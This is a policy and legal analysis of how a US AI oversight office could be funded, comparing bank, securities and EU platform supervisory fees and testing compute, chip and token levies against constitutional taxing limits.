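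An AI office could use a similar surcharge for a developer whose safety problems take up extra staff time. If the office divided its $120 million in proportion to revenue but counted Developer D's revenue twice, D's bill would rise from $7.7 million to $14.5 million, and A's would fall from $46.2 million to $43.4 million. The surcharge should roughly match the cost of the extra work. If it doesn't, D can argue that the surcharge is a penalty, and will probably also dispute its safety rating.

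The OCC sets its own rates. On 1 December 2026 it announced a 25% cut in its main assessment rates for 2027, partly because its surplus had grown well beyond its yearly needs (Newsroom America, *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027*, 2026). It had made its fifth cut since 2017 only the year before (OCC, 2025). Banks had to wait for the Comptroller to decide that they were paying too much, whereas paragraph (d) of the model clause would require the Director to correct any excess in the next year's bills.

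### The Federal Reserve's bill for the largest groups

Section 318 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve Board to charge the largest banking groups for their supervision. The total must equal the expenses that the Board "estimates are necessary or appropriate" for supervising and regulating them. Since 2018 the charge has applied to groups with at least $100 billion in assets, up from $50 billion.

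According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Assessment Fees*, the Board divided $721 million among 51 companies for 2024. Each paid $50,000 plus a rate on its assets. The rate was $30.20 per $1 million of assets for the 22 largest or most complex companies and $26.37 for the other 29. A company with $1 trillion in assets therefore owed about $30 million, and one with $150 billion owed about $4 million. The rates differ because Congress loosened the rules in 2018 for companies with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets and told the Board to adjust their charges to match. The Board moved 10% of the smaller companies' share onto the larger ones.

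The Federal Reserve surveys its staff about how they spend their time, estimates the total cost of supervising all 51 companies, and divides that cost among them according to their assets. It doesn't track what each company costs to supervise. An AI office could do the same and avoid arguments over individual timesheets.

However, this method makes the bill depend heavily on accounting choices. Between 2022 and 2023, the Federal Reserve's total spending on supervision and regulation rose from $2,466 million to $2,548 million, but the part it attributed to the largest companies fell from $912 million to $625 million. A new cost accounting system was a major reason. The Federal Reserve bills companies for a three-year average of these costs, so the drop reached them gradually. Averaging would also smooth the fees charged by an AI office whose legal costs jumped in the year of a contested suspension.

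A company has 30 days to appeal, and it can argue only that the charge doesn't apply to it or that the Board got its assets wrong. An AI law could set up the same quick appeal inside the office, which would correct factual mistakes without reopening the whole budget. A developer could still challenge the rest in court.

### A rate that follows the appropriation

Stock exchanges and FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, pay the SEC a small fee based on the value of securities sales. Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78ee) requires the SEC to set a rate "reasonably likely to produce aggregate fee collections" equal to its regular appropriation for the year.

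The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) shows how the agency calculates its fee. Congress appropriated $2,149 million on 3 February 2026, and the SEC forecast that investors would sell $104.1 trillion of securities between 4 April and the end of August. Dividing the appropriation by the forecast sales gives $20.60 per $1 million of sales, which became the new rate on 4 April.

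For almost eleven months before that, the rate was zero. The SEC (2025) cut it from $27.80 on 14 May 2025 because it expected to have collected its whole 2025 appropriation by mid-May. It couldn't set a new rate until Congress passed the next appropriation, and a new rate starts only 60 days after that. The SEC forecast that investors would sell about $151.6 trillion of securities free of the fee between September 2025 and early April 2026. If the SEC had been able to spread the 2026 fee over the full twelve months, the rate would have been about $8.40.

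The SEC kept operating while the rate was zero because its budget comes from the appropriation, which the fees only offset. Its arrangement is a working example of the "ordinary budget" ending for the model clause. Under that ending, paragraph (a) would require assessments equal to the office's appropriation, and the Director would have no control over the total. Yearly bills would also avoid the SEC's problem of recovering a whole year's cost from only some months of trading.

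### The European charge on large platforms

The existing charge most like an AI assessment is probably the European Union's supervisory fee, because it falls on a small group of technology companies. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets rules for online services, with extra duties for "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these largest services and must recover the cost through the yearly fee, which Americans would call an assessment. In June 2026 there were 23 such platforms and two such search engines.

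The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year, then subtracts any surplus from the last completed year or adds any deficit.
2. It divides the total among the services according to how many days of the year each one was subject to the rules and how many monthly users it has in the EU.
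3. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of worldwide net income in the previous financial year. If the company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the group's profit counts.
4. It moves whatever the cap removed onto the companies still below their caps, and repeats this until it has allocated the full cost.

The platforms paid €54.8 million in 2025 to cover supervision in 2026, and all of them paid on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The same report shows that the Commission spent €42.6 million in 2025 instead of the €58.2 million it had forecast, partly because it hired staff later than planned. The Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2026) subtracts that surplus from the next bill, reducing it from €58.5 million to €42.9 million. Taxpayers covered the about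 €3.6 million that the Commission also spent in 2025 on general policy work and smaller services.

The cap would not work for an AI office. Even if all of the six developers' $156 billion in revenue were profit, a 0.05% fee would raise only $78 million. A developer that lost money would pay nothing, and the others would have to cover its share. Meta has objected that loss-making companies with huge user bases escape the European fee (PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025)).

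### Why the Commission lost in court

Meta and TikTok sued over their first bills. On 10 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the decisions that set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

The problem was that the Commission's method for counting users wasn't in a delegated act. The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to put the "detailed methodology" for the fee in one. The Commission has to consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object before it takes effect. The delegated act the Commission adopted in 2023 had a formula that used each service's number of users, but it didn't explain how to count them. It only listed possible sources, the last of which was any other information available to the Commission.

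The platforms counted their users in different ways, and some wanted their figures kept confidential. The Commission therefore made its own estimates using data from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It described this method in an annex to each company's bill. The bills are implementing acts, which don't go through the same scrutiny as delegated acts.

In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court did not object to a common method for counting users, since the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. But it held that the method was an essential part of the fee calculation and belonged in the delegated act. The court was not persuaded by the Commission's argument that a detailed method would need updating every year.

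The Commission kept the money because the General Court left the annulled bills in force until the Commission fixes the problem, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final. The court had found no error in TikTok's basic duty to pay, and it worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to do its supervisory work. *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) announced the same arrangement for Meta.

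That deadline has not started to run, because the Commission appealed both judgments. It filed the Meta appeal on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*). In June 2026 the Commission was still using the 2023 act to estimate the next fee.

More companies have sued, and by the end of March 2026 eleven cases were pending, including the two under appeal, from Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat. The latest complaints cover the use of group-wide profit and the way the Commission measures users (MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee published in EU* (2026)). The General Court left TikTok's other objections undecided in 2025, including one about the cap, so the Commission could correct the way it counts users and still lose on another objection.

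An American office would make much the same mistake if it explained its method of measuring revenue only in the letters sent with its bills, without first taking public comments on it. A US court might also leave the bills in force while the office corrected the mistake, as the D.C. Circuit did with the NRC's fees in *Allied-Signal*, but the office couldn't count on that.

### Dividing $120 million

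The table divides the example office's whole budget in several ways. The hours columns are based on a hypothetical 150,000 staff hours a year spent examining the six developers: 45,000 on A, 37,500 on B, 30,000 on C, 18,000 on D, 12,000 on E and 7,500 on F. Each hour costs $800, a high rate because it also covers rule-writing and incident reports. The last column applies a cap like the European one, but set at 0.1% of revenue, and moves the excess onto A, B and C.

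| Developer | Equal shares | By revenue | By examination hours | By hours, with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $46.2 million | $36.0 million | $41.6 million |
| B | $20 million | $38.5 million | $30.0 million | $34.7 million |
| C | $20 million | $23.1 million | $24.0 million | $27.7 million |
| D | $20 million | $7.7 million | $14.4 million | $10.0 million |
| E | $20 million | $3.8 million | $9.6 million | $5.0 million |
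| F | $20 million | $0.8 million | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |

Equal shares are simple but hard to justify. They amount to 2% of F's revenue and 0.03% of A's, and nothing suggests that F costs as much to supervise as A does. A company in F's position would have a good argument that its charge bears no reasonable relationship to the cost of regulating it.

A split by revenue charges every company the same 0.08% and requires only one figure from each. But revenue may have little to do with how much work a company creates for the office. A company could earn billions from an old model that needs hardly any testing, while a smaller rival releases three new ones.

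Billing by the hour matches fees more closely to the office's work, but it makes small companies' bills unpredictable. Suppose F contests a suspension order and the office spends an extra 15,000 hours on the case. F's bill rises from $6 million to $16.4 million, which might stop a small company from defending itself at all. If the office bills by the hour, the law should exclude time spent on hearings and lawsuits. The model clause already does this by limiting hourly charges to testing.

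### What a developer could contest

Once the law fixes the total, the other five developers must cover every dollar that one avoids paying, so developers may sue over each other's bills as well as their own.

Exemptions are an obvious target for legal challenges. Under a revenue split, exempting F would add about $800,000 to the other firms' combined fees. Exempting a nonprofit or a university laboratory with large computing costs might add more, and since *Allied-Signal* the office would need a reason that it applied consistently. Congress can avoid much of this legal risk by writing the exemptions into the statute.

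How the office treats corporate groups affects far more money. Suppose Developer D belongs to a group that earns $300 billion a year, mostly from advertising. If the office counts only D's own revenue, D owes $7.7 million. If it counts the whole group's, D owes $80.7 million and A's bill drops to $16.1 million. Counting only AI revenue avoids that jump, but a company that builds AI into its search engine or office software has a lot of freedom to choose which sales to call AI revenue.

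The choice between worldwide and domestic revenue has a similar effect. The Federal Reserve counts an American group's worldwide assets but only the US operations of a foreign one. If Developer B were foreign and earned $10 billion of its $50 billion in the United States, that rule would cut its bill from $38.5 million to $10.3 million and raise A's to $62.1 million, even though B's models would take just as long to test. Charging every firm on worldwide revenue would match the office's costs better, though a foreign developer would probably object to paying an American regulator on sales made in Japan.

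Companies also enter and leave supervision during the year. The OCC charges new banks for part of the period and refunds half of a six-month bill to a bank that leaves early enough. The Commission charges for the number of days a company is supervised. The Federal Reserve bills only companies that meet its criteria on 31 December, so a company that drops out in November owes nothing for that year. In the example, if Developer C stopped building frontier models in June and got half its fee back, the office would be $11.5 million short. A new developer might have no revenue from the previous year but a first model that needs a lot of testing. The hourly charge would at least cover the testing.

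Congress could settle most of these points by adding a few sentences to paragraph (b):

> A developer's revenue is the worldwide revenue that it and every company under common control with it earned from AI models and services. This revenue is calculated under rules that the Director shall issue before sending the first assessments. A developer that this Act covers for part of a year owes a share for the days covered. A developer that disputes its share shall pay it when due and may recover any excess with interest.

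Drafting can do less to reduce the risks of relying on so few payers. A bank with $4 trillion in assets, about the size of the largest, pays roughly 17% of the Federal Reserve's charge, while Developer A would pay 38% of the AI office's. If A left, the other five would pay $1.25 per $1,000 of revenue instead of 77 cents. The ten-week reserve would cover only half of A's yearly bill. A would also know how much the office depended on its fees, and there is some evidence that bank supervisors favour the firms that pay them.

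## Test a levy on compute against the taxing clauses

A levy on computing power could make the office less dependent on Developer A, because thousands of companies buy or rent AI chips. Most of them have no dealings with the office, so a charge on them is a tax, and only Congress can impose it. Four constitutional limits apply. Congress has to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, set other taxes uniformly across the country and leave exports untaxed, and the First Amendment restricts taxes that single out speakers. The effect of each limit depends mainly on what the levy measures.

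### Five things to measure

| Base | Who would send in the money | How to pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | The chip designer or importer | Install the chips abroad |
| Chips owned | The owner, once a year | Hold the chips through a foreign company |
| Chip-hours rented | The cloud company | Build a data centre instead of renting |
| Training operations | The developer | Train more efficiently, or under-report |
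| Tokens produced | The company that runs the model | Run an open model on private machines |

A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Developers usually bill customers by the token.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that the company that sends in a tax need not be the one that owes it. A cloud company could collect a levy on rented chips from its customers, much as a shop collects sales tax. A levy on chip sales would require the fewest tax returns, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. Nvidia would send in most of the money, but the office doesn't supervise Nvidia, so it would have little reason to go easy on it.

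Some chips are never sold. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and uses many of them in its data centres. Federal excise law already deals with similar cases by treating a manufacturer that uses its own taxable product as if it had sold it.

Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax to fund a regulator should be based on the activity that makes oversight necessary, such as frontier training compute. This fits the purpose better than a tax on all chips, most of which never train a frontier model, but training compute is much harder to measure.

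### Who has proposed what

There were many AI tax proposals in 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a token tax, a computer equipment tax and a chip tariff or export fee. The main bills would spend the money on jobs, communities or payments to the public, and none would fund a safety regulator.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the most radical proposal in June. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) would impose an "excise tax" that companies would pay in shares. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, models or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of its equity. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion, which would halve every existing owner's stake.

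A public fund would hold the shares. Congress could spend about 5% of the fund's average value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing. The fund would also pay for a seven-member commission, which would vote the shares and put directors on company boards to promote public safety, among other goals. The commission would provide some oversight as a shareholder, but the bill doesn't require it to write safety rules or test models.

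In August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10044, which would tax large AI companies on their tokens or their revenue, whichever tax is larger. The rates would start at 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of revenue, and both would rise if unemployment went above 5% (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A company that used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself (Office of Rep. Greg Casar). All the receipts would go to a trust fund for a new federal jobs programme (PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary). If all $156 billion of the example developers' revenue counted, the 3% rate would raise $4.7 billion a year, or 39 times what the office costs.

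The California proposal came from Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor in 2026. He wanted to charge AI companies a fraction of a cent per token and spend the money on education, retraining and payments to residents, according to Barrientos's *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) reported that in May he still had not said what fraction. It would have to be tiny, because if a model sells for $10 per million tokens, each token costs a thousandth of a cent, and a tax of even a tenth of a cent would multiply the price by about 100.

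Other proposals would tax data centres' revenue or electricity use. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wants to tax data-centre operators' gross receipts, partly to help workers who lose their jobs. Representative Andrea Salinas, also an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as public lands, affordable housing and hazardous waste cleanup, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. About 7% of that would pay for the example office.

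Faivre and Cen argue for using an AI tax to pay for oversight. They note that the fiscal 2026 appropriations gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, no more than $10 million, and that tobacco companies already pay for their own regulation by the FDA.

### Owning a chip and using one

The Constitution requires Congress to apportion direct taxes by population but does not define them. The first case on the question was *Hylton v. United States* (1796), about a yearly federal tax on carriages. Justice Samuel Chase used an example to explain why apportioning such a tax would be absurd (reprinted in Oxford University Press, 2013). Two states with equal populations would owe equal totals, so if one had 1,000 carriages and the other had 100, an owner in the first might pay $8 while an owner in the second paid $80.

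Apportionment would work even worse for chips. If Congress apportioned a $120 million tax on AI chips, a state with 10 million people would owe about $3.5 million. The tax would be $3.50 per chip if the state had a million chips and $3,500 per chip if it had a thousand. A state with no chips would still owe a share, but it would have no one to tax.

The justices upheld the carriage tax as an indirect tax. Chase thought direct taxes were probably only taxes on land and head taxes, which charge a person for existing. Justice William Paterson wrote that "all taxes on expenses or consumption are indirect taxes", according to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2016). If that were the whole of the law, Congress could tax chips every year as freely as it once taxed carriages.

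A century later, in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895), the Court took a wider view and struck down the federal income tax, reasoning that a tax on the rent from land is a tax on the land itself. When it reheard the case, it applied the same treatment to personal property (property other than land and buildings) and the income from it. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, lets Congress tax incomes without apportionment, but it does not mention taxes on property.

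Chief Justice Roberts reviewed this history in *NFIB*, the health insurance case, and remarked that the Court had continued to treat taxes on personal property as direct after 1913. The remark was dictum, meaning the Court did not need it to decide the case, because going without insurance is not property.

The most recent case is *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian company and owed nearly $15,000 in tax on profits that it had earned but never paid out to them. They argued that this was a tax on their shares. Seven justices rejected their challenge. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the company itself having received the income, and on Congress's long practice of taxing shareholders on some companies' profits.

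In *Moore v. United States*, Justice Kavanaugh described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property and indirect taxes as taxes on activities or transactions. The Heritage Foundation's *After Moore v. U.S., Wealth Taxes Are Only Mostly Dead* argues that such statements would undermine a tax on the value of property. That seems a fair reading, although Kavanaugh wrote that the Court was not deciding the question. The Congressional Research Service also calls the ruling narrow.

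Chips are personal property, so a yearly tax on owning them would fit Kavanaugh's description of a direct tax. Its defenders would have to persuade the Court to follow the result in *Hylton* rather than what it has written since 1895. A tax on selling a chip falls on a transaction, and a tax on running one falls on an activity, so neither should need apportionment. The yearly aircraft charge that the Court upheld in 1978 was likewise a tax on an activity, the use of planes in the country's airspace.

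Even with "use" in the statute, a court could conclude that Congress had taxed ownership if a company owed the same amount on a chip that sat in a warehouse all year. A safer clause would start the charge when a chip begins running in a data centre, or base it on the hours the chip runs.

The Sanders bill runs a bigger risk. It calls the charge an excise on AI "activity", and in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911) the Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation. But that tax was 1% of a year's net income, while the Sanders bill would take half of a company's ownership regardless of what the company did that year. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article that inspired the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect owners to argue that it is a direct tax and that it takes private property without compensation. They reply that the reach of the apportionment rule is far from certain. That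 is true, but a drafter who wants steady income for a regulator doesn't need to rely on an unsettled question.

### Uniform across the country

Congress must apply an indirect tax uniformly throughout the United States, but this rule has rarely stopped a tax. It doesn't require each state to contribute the same amount, so a levy on data centres could fall mostly on Virginia and Texas as long as the same rate applied everywhere.

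Congress can name a place in a tax law if it has a good reason. In 1980 it taxed the extra profits that oil producers made when price controls ended, but exempted certain oil from northern Alaska. Producers elsewhere sued, and in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983) a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the exemption. The Court held that a tax is uniform when Congress defines what it taxes without referring to geography. When Congress does refer to geography, judges look closely for signs that it meant to favour a region. Congress had evidence that drilling a well in Alaska could cost 15 times as much as elsewhere, and most Alaskan oil was still taxed.

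A compute levy could therefore exempt small clusters, or data centres that supply their own electricity, wherever they are. An exemption for "data centres in Ohio" would need to be justified by evidence about Ohio, and winning a senator's vote would not be a justification. Casar's bill ties its rate to national unemployment, so the rate is the same in every state. If a later draft used each state's unemployment rate instead, companies would pay different rates in different states, and a court would probably require a justification.

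### Chips sold abroad

The Export Clause is much stricter, because it bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this ban even to taxes that treat exports like everything else. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), it held by six votes to two that the government could not collect a general 4% federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers when the insurance covered goods in the course of export. IBM had shipped products to its subsidiaries abroad, which insured some of the cargo with foreign insurers.

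Two years later, the government defended a charge on cargo as a fee. Since 1986, anyone shipping cargo through a port had owed a percentage of its value, by then 0.125%, which went into a fund for maintaining harbours. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court unanimously struck the charge down for exports, despite the dedicated fund. A real fee would have been lawful, but this charge depended on the cargo's value, which is a poor measure of how much dredging the ship requires.

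These two cases are a problem for an arrangement that President Trump announced in August 2025, under which Nvidia and AMD would receive licences to sell certain AI chips to China and the government would receive 15% of the revenue. That share has no connection to the cost of processing a licence, so the charge would fail the *U.S. Shoe* test for a fee. Federal export-control law also forbids charging for licence applications, and no statute clearly authorised the president to take a share.

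Nvidia's main supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government's best defence would have been that a chip shipped straight from there to China is not exported from an American state. It could also have argued that the companies had agreed to pay, but that is less convincing because they could not get the licences any other way.

No court decided the point, because the companies preferred paying to losing the sales, and the plan changed within months. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) presents the 15% fee as a model for taxing AI's inputs, but overstates what had happened by saying that the United States "already imposes" it. When Nvidia reported its results in late August 2025, the government had published no rule for collecting the money, and the company had sold none of the chips in question to Chinese customers in the quarter it was reporting.

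In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the sales. The following month he turned the share into a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States, exempting chips for use in American data centres. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because they pass through the United States for testing.

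This version is easier to defend. Congress may tax imports, and the tariff rests on the trade law that the Supreme Court read in 1976 to allow import licence fees, rather than on the emergency law in *Learning Resources*. An exporter could still argue that a duty on chips that are only passing through is in substance an export tax. The arrangement is mainly a warning for drafters, because it depends on a president's bargain with two companies and none of the money is reserved for AI oversight.

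A compute levy should exempt exported chips and refund any tax already paid on them. Congress may tax a factory's output in general, including goods the owner plans to sell abroad, but the Export Clause protects a chip once it is on its way out of the country.

### Chips, paper and ink

In 1971 Minnesota began taxing the paper and ink that publishers used, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth a year. Only 11 publishers owed anything that year, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck the tax down under the First Amendment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion did not require proof that the state wanted to punish newspapers. She reasoned that a tax on the press alone, and on a few large papers within it, lets the government threaten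 them. Minnesota's only real justification was revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses in general.

A compute levy on frontier developers would look a lot like this tax, because chips are to a language model roughly what paper and ink are to a newspaper. With a high threshold, only six developers would pay, and developer A would owe 38% of the total if the levy were proportional to revenue. Developers would certainly cite the case.

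Anyone challenging the levy under the First Amendment would first have to show that building a model is speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use models to write, but not its weights or the hardware. The law is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

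Even if a court treated developers as speakers, the reason for the charge would matter. O'Connor's opinion allows a special tax on the press if a special characteristic of the press justifies it. Minnesota had no such justification. Congress would, because frontier models create a need for testing and supervision that other businesses don't. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Court also let a town charge parade organisers for the cost of administering the licence and keeping order. An assessment that raises only what oversight costs should therefore survive, but a levy on the same six companies for the general Treasury would have much the same weakness as Minnesota's tax.

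A tax on every sale of a data-centre chip is even safer, because banks, oil companies and weather services would pay it too. In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991) the Court let Arkansas apply its general sales tax to cable television even though newspapers were exempt. The tax covered many kinds of business and did not depend on what the cable companies showed.

That last condition rules out some designs. In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?*, Avi-Yonah (2025) proposes scoring AI systems on harms such as defamatory "hallucinations" and copyright infringement, then taxing them according to their scores. If the rate depended on what a model writes, judges would probably apply their strictest test. Such a tax would also be a bad way to fund a regulator because, as Avi-Yonah explains, a perfect regulatory tax stops the behaviour it targets and so raises nothing.

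### How small the rate could be

In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that pace, its annual data-centre sales would be about $431 billion, and a levy of 0.028% on them would raise the office's $120 million.

| Rate | Yearly receipts | Tax on a $40,000 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028% | $120 million | $11 |
| 1% | $4.3 billion | $400 |

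The 1% rate would raise about 36 times what the office costs, and the price of a chip has as little to do with the cost of supervising AI as the value of a cargo had to do with the cost of dredging. The levy is therefore a tax in substance, like a 1% charge on developers' compute spending, and the bill should start in the House.

Even at 0.028%, the levy would not be a fee for most payers. A hospital that buys chips to read X-rays, for example, creates no work for the office. Congress can still impose the charge as an excise, and at $11 a chip few buyers would bother to sue. The bill should start in the House anyway, because the Supreme Court has left open whether it must when the money funds a programme unrelated to the payers.

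The $431 billion covers Nvidia's worldwide sales, including networking equipment, chips that the Export Clause protects, and chips that go from Taiwan to foreign buyers without entering the United States. If only half of it were taxable, the rate would have to double to 0.056%. But AMD and the companies that design their own chips would add to the base.

The tax base can also change quickly. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, so a rate that raised $120 million one year could have raised $240 million the next. Chip sales could fall just as fast if developers stopped building data centres. The Treasury would therefore have to reset the rate every year, as the SEC does with its fee on securities sales, and the office would need an appropriation or a reserve to cover any shortfall.

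### Operations and tokens are harder to count

A levy on training operations would fall more closely on the companies the office supervises. But the number of operations is a poor and worsening guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A levy starting at that threshold, the usual one in law, would have missed most of a leading developer's new models.

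Suppose the office's 12 models a year each took exactly 10²⁶ operations to train, and the levy was $10 million per 10²⁶ operations. It would raise $120 million a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If developers used those gains to train equally capable models with a sixth of the computing, the levy would raise $20 million, and the office would have just as much testing to do. In practice, developers would use much of the saving to train better models, so receipts might fall less or even rise, but the office could not budget reliably.

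The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* makes the same objection to taxing training compute, and adds that such a tax discourages the training that makes models better. Sanders's bill tries to correct for efficiency gains. It defines AI models by a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and orders the Treasury to adjust the number each year so that it stays equivalent to 10²⁵ today. That is sensible, but officials would have to estimate each year how much training methods had improved, and a lot of money would depend on their estimate.

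Operations are also hard to measure. A statute would have to settle whether to count failed runs, later fine-tuning, and the compute an older model used to write some of the training data. Operations also differ in precision, and modern chips can do several low-precision calculations in the time one high-precision calculation takes. Outsiders can't easily check a developer's figure. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high.

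These weaknesses would matter less if Congress fixed the total to be raised and used operations only to divide it among developers. A shrinking base would then not reduce the office's income, though each developer would still have a reason to report fewer operations than its rivals.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, prefer taxing tokens to taxing operations. If a developer finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half while a token tax stays the same. They want to tax the economic value of work that AI takes over from people, and their argument is good for that purpose. It is less useful for a safety regulator, because an old chatbot can produce trillions of harmless tokens while a dangerous new model, still inside the company, produces very few.

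Tokens aren't a standard unit either. Each developer divides text into tokens differently, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Models also produce reasoning that the customer never sees, which makes under-reporting easy. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies use their records to check developers' counts. If that failed, a developer would pay according to the average for its type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers haven't yet solved the first two steps, so for now auditors would need full access.

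Casar's bill avoids part of this problem by taxing the tokens' market value and comparing it with revenue. A developer gains little by under-counting tokens if it owes 3% of its sales, which tax inspectors already know how to check. But a company that runs a model for its own staff makes no sale. Irwin and colleagues describe the same gap for firms that host open models themselves, and suggest that governments keep a registry of advanced chips to find these firms.

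A tax on rented chip-hours has a similar gap, because a developer that owns its data centres rents nothing. Faivre and Cen would extend the tax to a company's own use. They think the tax would have to be an amount per hour, since a company doesn't charge itself a price. A company can also avoid the tax by training a model abroad. Taxing by the customer's location, as Avi-Yonah and Irwin and colleagues suggest, would reach a model's sales wherever its servers are, but it can't reach a training run that has no customers yet.

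The best protection against all this is a low rate. Owners might move a data centre to Norway to keep half of their company, but not to save $11 a chip.

### A clause for chips

If Congress wanted the chip market to pay for the office, the tax could read like this:

> (a) Whoever first sells, leases or uses a covered chip in the United States owes a tax on its price. Each year the Secretary of the Treasury shall set the rate, at no more than 0.1 percent, so that expected receipts equal the amount appropriated for the office.
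>
> (b) A company that uses a chip of its own design owes the tax on the price a buyer would have paid.
>
> (c) No tax is due on a chip that the seller exports before anyone uses it in the United States. The Secretary shall refund any tax already paid on such a chip.

Paragraph (a) taxes a sale, a lease or a first use, so it avoids the question of whether owning a chip is taxable. The word "first" prevents the Treasury from collecting again each time someone rents the chip. The 0.1% ceiling is about three and a half times the rate needed if all of Nvidia's data-centre sales counted, which leaves room for a smaller domestic base. The ceiling would also help satisfy the justices who dissented over the phone charge, though they might still want Congress to set the rate itself. At these amounts, Congress could set the rate at 0.06% and let the Treasury keep any surplus.

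The clause works with the "ordinary budget" arrangement. The tax could replace the yearly fee on the six developers, who would still pay the hourly charge for testing their own models. The office would then lose much less revenue if Developer A left. Nvidia and its customers would question why they should pay for the supervision of six other companies, and Congress would have to decide whether a steadier budget was worth the dispute.

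## Decide whether a private industry body may collect the money

Some AI executives would rather pay a private body than a government office. Their model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, which charges its members directly and doesn't need Congress to approve its budget. A similar body for AI could hire testers at industry salaries and start work without waiting for an appropriation. But a private body that can make companies pay, or keep their products off the market, faces constitutional limits, and courts are still deciding how those limits apply to FINRA.

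### The plan for a FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. A US standards body would write tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and run some of them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wants "substantial" funding, probably mostly from industry, but he doesn't explain how to divide the cost or what would happen to a developer that refused to pay.

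Demis Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed AI watchdog running by the end of the year, with a mostly independent board that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Many in the industry were ready to listen after an export-control order in June froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. With no established procedure to follow, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

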